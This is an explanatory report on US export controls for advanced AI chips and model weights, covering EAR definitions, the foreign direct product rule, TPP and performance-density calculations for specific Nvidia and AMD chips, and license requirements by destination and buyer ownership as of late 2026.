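# US export controls on AI chips and open-weight models: what needs a license, how allied countries comply, and how well the controls work

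## How US export controls apply to chips and AI models

Export controls are laws that limit what people and companies may send to other countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. From January 2025 until November 2026 it also listed the weights of some AI models, though BIS never enforced that part. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unauthorized exports (BIS, Federal Register, 2026).

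Each entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090; some related products carry other numbers that end in ".z". Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item depends on the country, the recipient and the use, and an exporter who meets the conditions of a license exception can ship without applying. BIS reviews applications under policies it has announced in advance, which range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. When BIS relaxed its review policy for some chips bound for China in January 2026, exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one.

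The government is concerned about remote access to advanced chips because large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models useful for weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military and intelligence work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The main objection to restricting this access is that foreign cloud companies may buy from the Chinese firm Huawei if they can't use American chips freely. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) raised this possibility for Southeast Asia.

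### What counts as an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". This covers both a crate of servers and a design file attached to an email. An item that passes through one country on its way to another is an export to the final destination, so a chip sent to Shanghai through Dubai is an export to China.

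A reexport sends an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a company in Malaysia that sends such servers to Vietnam makes a reexport, even if no American is involved. The distinction between exports and reexports can decide whether a sale goes ahead. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of license applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China. The Federal Register notice kept the presumption of denial for reexports, which include an H200 shipped to Shanghai directly from a factory in Taiwan.

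Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the item does not move. A data center in Thailand makes a transfer if it sells its servers to another company in the country. It can also make one if it keeps the servers in place but puts them to a different use.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the release is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Talking about it can be a release, as can letting someone see equipment that reveals how it works. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rules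 do not apply to people who have become US citizens or permanent residents. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship normally governs. The Bureau's *Deemed exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian who becomes British and counts as British, even with both passports. So showing the confidential manufacturing instructions for a controlled chip to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is a deemed export to China, but it would not be if the engineer had a green card. Outside the United States, a release to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport.

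Renting computing power is harder to place. A customer in Shanghai who rents time on a server in Malaysia receives no chip and learns no technology, so none of these definitions plainly fits. BIS saw the difficulty early. The National Law Review quotes its statement of October 2023 that it was "concerned regarding the potential for China to use" cloud services to undermine the chip controls, and that it was still considering a response. A lasting response came three years later, when the remote access rule of November 2026 attached a license requirement to the chips inside data centers that serve such customers. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that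 US agencies now use for AI, under Executive Order 14434.)

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips largely in the United States and pay other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A finished chip can go from Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore without entering the United States. It still falls under the EAR because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

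The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets a product test and an origin test for advanced chips. To meet the product test, the product must be on the control list as 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related .z entries. A chip meets the origin test if it is the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR. It also meets the origin test if it comes from a plant that is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is.

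The origin test is easy to meet because one essential machine is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as whatever results immediately from the use of the technology or software, and a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. If a foundry in Taiwan etches or tests its wafers on a machine built with the listed US technology, its advanced AI chips are subject to the EAR, regardless of who designed them or owns the foundry. Leading chip factories all rely on some American equipment, so few advanced AI chips fall outside the EAR. In May 2025, BIS announced that it presumes even Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips to be subject to the EAR for this reason.

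Until January 2025, the rule covered a foreign-made chip only if the seller knew it was going to a listed country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, replaced that list with "worldwide". BIS has since removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this change, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

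A chip that TSMC makes for a customer in Germany is thus subject to the EAR, but the sale may not need a license. The foreign direct product rule determines only whether US law applies. Whether a license is required depends on the chip's classification, destination, end use and end user. The EAR still applies after the sale, so if the German customer resells the chip abroad, that sale is a reexport and the customer has to check it against US rules.

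Foreign-made goods can also fall under the EAR because of what they contain. A server assembled in Mexico from American parts is subject to the rules if its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, known as the *de minimis* threshold. The remote access rule has no such threshold, so a single controlled chip inside a foreign-made machine is enough for that rule to apply.

### Chip performance, cluster size and training compute

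BIS measures a single chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the maximum number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, far above the 4,800 at which the strictest part of 3A090 covers a chip regardless of its size. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. If the same chip performed 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP would still be 16,000.

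For a cluster of chips that work together, BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips. A thousand of the imaginary chips have an aggregate TPP of 16 million. The remote access rule sets its limit at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which a customer passes with just over 750 such chips. TPP and aggregate TPP are both rates, so neither depends on how long the chips run.

Training compute is a total, like distance traveled. It is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and for most language models a simple estimate comes close:

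training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

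The time this takes depends on the size of the cluster. At full speed, a thousand of the imaginary chips perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, but training keeps chips busy for only part of the time. At 40 percent of peak, the run takes about 182 days. Ten thousand chips, if equally well used, would finish the same computation in about 18 days. A limit on chip speed therefore raises the number of chips, or the months, that a developer needs to reach a given amount of training compute, but it does not cap that amount.

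The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for model weights at 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times the total in this example. The thousand chips would need almost eight years to reach that threshold, which helps explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that controlling large clusters would also control who could train the most advanced models. BIS treated training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and acknowledged that better measures might appear. It counted later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the threshold, but not data collection and preparation.

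Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Training by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and learns from the results, needs a separate calculation. An estimate from published figures can easily be off by a factor of two, so a model close to a legal threshold would need a more precise count of its training compute.

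### Why a copied model cannot be recalled

A new AI model produces nonsense until training gradually adjusts its parameters to make the outputs useful. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The model's structure and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train, so anyone who has the weights has, for most purposes, the model. They can run it on their own machines, train it further, and more easily remove the safeguards its developer added to stop it from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon.

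Weights are also stored as ordinary computer files. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model above takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who downloads it can make a perfect copy and pass it on, and the developer cannot delete the copies or find out how many exist. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged in January 2025 that a single diversion would be hard to contain, and it proposed a presumption of denial for most destinations.

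The AI Diffusion Rule relied on chips being physical goods. A chip is in one place at a time, comes with an order and an invoice, needs a building with a lot of electricity, and eventually fails. BIS planned to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips licensed to each country and subtract those that their owners lost, broke or resold. It could not make similar subtractions for a file of model weights, which can be copied.

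Chips are easier to control than model weights, but the difference is limited. A count of licensed chips shows only where they were supposed to go, and BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, and a thief still needs chips to serve millions of users. Still, a government that discovers a diverted shipment can try to seize the machines or cut off spare parts and further supplies. After weights leak, it can do little except try to prevent another leak.

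Most people use advanced models without having a copy of the weights. They send a request over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The developer can end that access at any time. The AI Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on this kind of access.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS began to require licenses to send advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment to China.
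- October 2023: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency revised the technical limits, covered more countries and extended the license requirement to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.
- April to December 2024: BIS clarified the chip rules in April, created a pre-approval scheme for foreign data centers in October, and in December added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
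- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing, limits by country and a control on model weights, and one day later published new checks for chip foundries and packaging firms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: After protests from industry and from allied governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.
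- January 2026: BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China and Macau, under conditions on supply, security and testing.
- June 2026: On June 12 the government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, as Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported, and by June 30 it had lifted the restrictions, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
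- November 2026: The remote access rule took effect on November 19, with license requirements for chips in data centers that serve companies from Macau and Country Group D:5 and for shipments to five more countries, and with the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The questions to ask, in order

Someone who wants to ship a chip, rent out a cluster or release a model can work through the rules as a series of questions in a fixed order. The later questions still apply even if an earlier one raises no problem.

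1. What is the item? The owner first establishes whether US law applies, if necessary through the foreign direct product rule, and then finds the ECCN. For a chip this means a calculation of its TPP and sometimes of its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area.
2. Where is it going? The final destination counts, and so does any later move to another country.
3. Who owns the recipient? Under the headquarters test, a data center in Frankfurt whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as Chinese for the chip rules, although a German-owned data center across the street may need no license.
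4. Who will use it, and for what? A recipient with acceptable owners may still rent the chips to customers who could not have bought them. Sellers gain nothing by not asking, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.
5. Will anyone publish anything? The question does not arise for hardware. For model weights it can be decisive: even the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send the most advanced closed models abroad, left weights alone once their developer had published them for anyone to download.

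## Calculating whether a chip meets the control thresholds

A manufacturer's datasheet contains most of the information an exporter needs to classify an AI chip. For the best-known data center chips, total processing performance (TPP) alone is enough to classify them.

### From the datasheet to TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the formula in a technical note to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

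MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what an AI chip does. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Datasheets usually count the same way, so the figure they list as TOPS, or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers, is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication.

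Nvidia lists about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the server version of the H100, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate is half as high, so it gives the same TPP. On some other chips, TPP varies with bit length, and the highest value counts. AMD's MI355X performs about 10,066 trillion operations per second on 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, but only half as many on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 40,300 at 8 bits and about 60,400 at 6 bits, so the exporter has to use 60,400.

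Nvidia also advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which software sets two of every four weights to zero and the chip skips them. The technical note requires the rate for dense matrices, with nothing skipped. Manufacturers often print the sparse figure in large type and explain in a footnote that the dense figure is half as large.

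TPP is a theoretical maximum, so a chip's TPP stays the same even if the chip runs at 40 percent of its peak in practice. The exporter uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) adds an outside check on those claims for H200-class chips bound for China by requiring an independent US laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

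### The limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b

Performance density corrects TPP for the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon, and one chip package may hold several. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind foundries use for their more advanced processes. Memory and logic dies with older, flat transistors do not count, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon.

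| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it meets any one row. Paragraph .a carries the stricter license requirements, and .b covers weaker data center chips. The limits date from October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 remote access rule.

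The next table applies the formulas to Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications. The figures for Rubin and the MI455X, the companies' 2026 generation, are those given at announcement. Rates are for dense operations, in trillions per second.

| Chip | Rate and bit length | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 242.5 at 8-bit | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 | 3A090.a |
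| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8-bit | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below .a and .b |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 624 at 8-bit | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8-bit | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8-bit | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 at 8-bit | 20,919 | about 8.7 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8-bit | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
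| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4-bit | 60,000 | not needed | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI355X | 10,066 at 6-bit | 60,400 | not needed | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4-bit | 140,000 | not needed | 22,000 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI455X | 40,000 at 4-bit | 160,000 | not needed | 19,600 | 3A090.a |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it is the same processor with better memory. The L4, a small card for running models and processing video, has a TPP far below 4,800, but it meets a.2 because its performance is high for a die of about 294 square millimeters. For Rubin, Nvidia also quotes 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when running trained models. Using that figure would give a TPP of 200,000 and the same classification.

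### Why BIS changed the test in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security created 3A090 in October 2022, for exports to China only. It covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included data transfer speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave the chips idle.

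But a designer could avoid the controls by making a chip that missed just one of the conditions, whichever was easier to miss. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 and called that chip the H800. Neither chip lost any speed at AI arithmetic. Engineers can also make up for slower links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

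In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. In one reply to a comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the current text of 3A090 does not contain it. Companies had also complained that "operation" was undefined, and one commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed with that commenter, but it simplified the calculation after first considering a practitioner's guide.

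Without the performance density threshold, a supplier could avoid the TPP limit by selling a larger number of smaller chips, each under 4,800, for the buyer to connect. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into five equal parts. Each would have a TPP of about 3,166, which is below the limit, but its area would also be a fifth of the original, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a.

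The density limits make a compliant chip expensive for its performance. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 4,800 ÷ 5.92 = 811 square millimeters of advanced silicon to stay out of .a, and the largest single die that chipmaking machines can print is about 858 square millimeters. To stay out of .b as well, the same chip would need 3,000 square millimeters. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs 750 square millimeters to stay out of both.

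Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers around these thresholds. It uses the full H100 die of 814 square millimeters but has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H800, Nvidia's earlier redesign for the same customers, had 100 percent.

### How memory entered the rules

TPP measures arithmetic speed, but when a chip runs a trained model, the limit is often how fast it can read memory. To write each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, which roughly caps the tokens per second each can generate for a single user. With many users at once, the chip can read the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the H100 is faster.

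Both chips owe this speed to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and mounted right beside the processor. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to the controls, now in paragraph 3A090.c. The paragraph covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

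A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second from an area of roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An ordinary graphics memory chip moves about 0.4. The gap is so wide that a manufacturer would have trouble designing useful HBM that stays under the threshold. Renaming the memory wouldn't exempt it, because the control applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standards. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the inclusion of HBM as a way to prevent loopholes. Chinese companies that design their own AI processors also need HBM, and in 2024 they still bought most of it from abroad.

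Paragraph .c applies to memory that a company ships separately. If HBM is in the same package as a processor, and the package's main function is processing, only TPP and performance density count. The H20, with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, therefore stayed outside 3A090 even after December 2024. BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 through an is-informed letter, in which the agency tells one company that a particular item needs a license. The letter also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth.

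The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used memory bandwidth in its licensing procedures. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required exporters who used one notification procedure to report a chip's memory bandwidth along with its TPP and density. The January 2026 review policy for China applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X is just under both limits. Memory bandwidth affects an exporter's chance of getting a license, but not whether 3A090 covers a finished processor. A processor with very fast memory still falls outside the entry if its TPP and density are low enough.

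### Graphics cards and servers

A modern gaming card can have a higher performance density than an A100. Nvidia's RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 on a die of 378 square millimeters, or 9.5 per square millimeter, which would put it well inside 3A090.a. It is exempt because a note to the entry excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if their TPP is below 4,800.

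The exemption ends above a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so 3A090.a covers it even though Nvidia sells it to gamers. Exporters may be able to use a license exception instead of applying for a license, however. Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750, for the Chinese market. It had earlier done the same with the RTX 4090, lowering its TPP from about 5,285 to 4,707.

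A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one chip that 3A090 covers. In 2023 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt machines with only one such chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then have avoided the chip controls by putting the chips into larger products. BIS does not count network routers or DNA sequencers as general-purpose computers. Servers with encryption features may fall under one of the related .z entries, which use the same chip limits. A gaming PC with an RTX 5080 falls under none of these entries, because a chip that the consumer note exempts does not count toward the machine's classification.

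### The presumption for foundries and packaging companies

A foundry makes a chip from its customer's design files and may know little about the final product. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a die made by TSMC, apparently for a different customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a presumption that advanced chips made by foundries meet the control thresholds. BIS said companies had asked for clearer procedures.

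The presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that exports such a chip must treat it as a data center chip under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. A distributor who later sells the same chip can classify it by its actual TPP and density.

Under the 2025 text, a foundry or packaging company could rebut the presumption in three ways:

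- An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or statement with a TPP and density below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Approved designers are companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted and listed. Authorized status is temporary and covers designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries. They must have no location or parent company in Macau or Country Group D:5, and must agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Eligibility was due to narrow in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December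 31, 2026. After that, a designer will have authorized status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application.

To estimate a chip's transistor count, a company can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit per square millimeter. The result is usually too high. For the A100, at about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, the estimate is about 74 billion, while Nvidia reports 54 billion. A chip whose estimate falls below the threshold is safe, and the company can count transistors from the design file in close cases.

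The transistor limit is a loose substitute for TPP and will get looser. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029 (the text has no separate figure for 2028). The L4 has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. A foundry making a similar chip could not use the transistor routes today but could from 2029, even though the chip's density puts it in 3A090.a.

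In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor routes to chips whose designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Russia or another country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, the concern was that Chinese investors could set up front companies in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit, and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

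The burden falls mainly on small designers without approved status, who were the main users of these routes, and on the companies that serve them. 이 counted six South Korean companies, including Samsung, among the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list. Morrison Foerster points out that the change depends on where the designer or its parent is based. A start-up in Singapore that designs a camera chip with 10 billion transistors now needs approval from BIS, or its foundry has to treat the chip as an AI accelerator.

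### Common errors

Sparse figures cause the most trouble for chips near a limit. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 D at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity. An exporter who multiplies that by 4 gets 9,500 and wrongly concludes that the card is over the limit, because its dense TPP is 4,750. Doubling a datasheet figure because the formula begins with a 2 also makes TPP twice as high as it should be, since the datasheet normally already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

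People can make the opposite mistake with chips that have several dies. The MI325X has eight compute dies, each with a TPP of about 2,615. The rule requires adding these together, which gives the chip a TPP more than four times the limit in a.1. Someone who instead divided the TPP of one die by the roughly 2,400 square millimeters of logic silicon in the whole package would get a density of about 1.1 and wrongly conclude that the chip is uncontrolled.

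The rules add up TPP within a package, but not across the packages in a server. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, but that total does not bring it under 4A090, because no single chip inside meets 3A090. Much larger numbers elsewhere in the rules, such as the 12 million TPP in the remote access rule, are totals for many chips and do not affect how a chip is classified. The same was true of the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, which was enough for about 1,700 H100s.

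### Do fixed thresholds age badly?

BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its numerical limits might need to change, but the 4,800 threshold has been the same since October 2022. A chip just below it had about 30 percent of the H100's TPP then and has about 3 percent of Rubin's now. If the aim is to keep China as far behind as possible, which was US policy when BIS wrote the limit, a fixed threshold serves that aim better each year. However, it also covers more ordinary products as chips improve. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded it within days of the first rule.

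TPP also becomes a poorer guide to how useful a chip is for any one job as manufacturers add shorter number formats. Nvidia's B300 scores 60,000 and the B200 scores 36,000, but most of the difference comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips are about equally fast at 16 bits, so a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gains little from the higher score.

Critics are right that a published limit invites redesign, and Nvidia's China products have repeatedly landed just below one. How much this matters depends on what the designer has to give up. Under the 2022 test, designers had to give up some link speed. Since 2023, they have had to give up most of the chip's arithmetic performance but none of its memory bandwidth, which no limit for finished processors covered. The H20 is a good argument for measuring more of a chip's specifications, but a weaker one for abandoning measurement,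 because BIS would then have to judge products one at a time.

Nvidia had built the H20 to the published limits, but after the letter from BIS in April 2025, it warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. A numerical limit lets a designer check a chip years before it ships, and lets a foundry in Taiwan and a distributor in Germany reach the same answer without asking the US government. If BIS had included a memory bandwidth limit in 2023, Nvidia would have known before it made the H20 whether the chip was controlled.

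## Deciding whether a shipment of chips needs a license

If a chip falls under 3A090.a, as the H100 and nearly all newer data center chips do, whether it needs a license usually depends on where it will end up and where the company receiving it is headquartered. The table shows whether some typical sales need a license in December 2026. It assumes that the recipient is on no US restricted-party list, has no military use for the chips, and does not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

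| Sale of a 3A090.a chip | License needed? |
|---|---|
| To a German-owned company in Germany | No |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| To a local company in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| To a US company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No, if the exporter meets the reporting terms |
| To a UAE government agency in the UAE | No |
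| To a UAE company that BIS has not approved | Yes |
| H200s from the United States to a company in China | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| B200s from the United States to a company in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

### The destination

The license requirement by destination covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the government created long before AI chips were a concern. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. D:4 lists countries of missile technology concern, including Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Countries that are also in Group A:5 or A:6, the lists of closer partners, are exempt, so a sale to an Israeli company needs no license even though Israel is in D:4.

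In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. An exporter doesn't need a license for these five countries if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. So Microsoft can equip its data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. Microsoft would still need a license if it planned to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than the remote access rule allows. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

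BIS added the five countries to the paragraph of the EAR that had until then covered the stronger .a chips. A separate paragraph covers the weaker .b chips, so someone sending .b chips to Thailand should check the text before assuming the shipment needs a license too.

According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026. That would normally have ended the license requirement, but BIS kept it for advanced chips except when every end user has BIS approval. UAE government agencies have that approval, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do not get it automatically. BIS also approved eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and two local companies, G42 and Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires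 on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it unless they have become US companies by then.

### The recipient's headquarters

Advanced chips shipped to a country such as Germany still need a license if the buyer belongs to a group headquartered in China. This headquarters test has applied since November 17, 2023.

BIS first wrote the headquarters test as a control on end users. For the .a chips, the AI Diffusion Rule then made it part of a worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some companies wondered whether the test still applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that BIS said on May 31, 2026 that the test had applied all along. In the meantime, some data centers had acquired chips without the licenses they needed. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" to keep using and servicing those chips until further notice, but it did not define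 the term.

The EAR does not settle whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. For example, a French group and a Chinese group might own equal shares of a data center in Marseille. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS once used the plural "ultimate parent companies", which Baker McKenzie thinks arguably prolongs the debate. A cautious seller would treat the joint venture as covered, especially since under the November 2026 rule BIS expects exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or Country Group D:5.

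A change in a country's groups can affect the headquarters test without affecting whether chips sent to that country need a license. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026 but kept it in D:1, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). As a result, chips sent to a Cambodian company's data center in Japan no longer need a license, although chips sent to Cambodia still do.

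Exporters also have to check the Entity List, on which BIS lists foreign companies and institutions that need a license to receive some or all US items. In September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended such restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. For AI chips, the rule makes little difference when the listed parent is Chinese, because the headquarters test already covers its subsidiaries. It would matter for, say, the German subsidiary of a listed Turkish company.

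### License exceptions and the review of applications

Few license exceptions are available for advanced chips. According to the legal news site Mondaq, exporters who face the headquarters test may use only the exceptions listed in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR.

One license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers the weaker .b chips and powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the RTX 5090. The exporter must notify BIS 25 days before shipping to a Chinese customer, and BIS can then require a license application. A companion exception covers less sensitive destinations and requires no notice. Neither exception covers the H100. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also kept one exception from the AI Diffusion Rule, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is meant for chips that cross borders during production. This exception matters more now that Malaysia, where many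 companies package chips and assemble servers, is a restricted destination.

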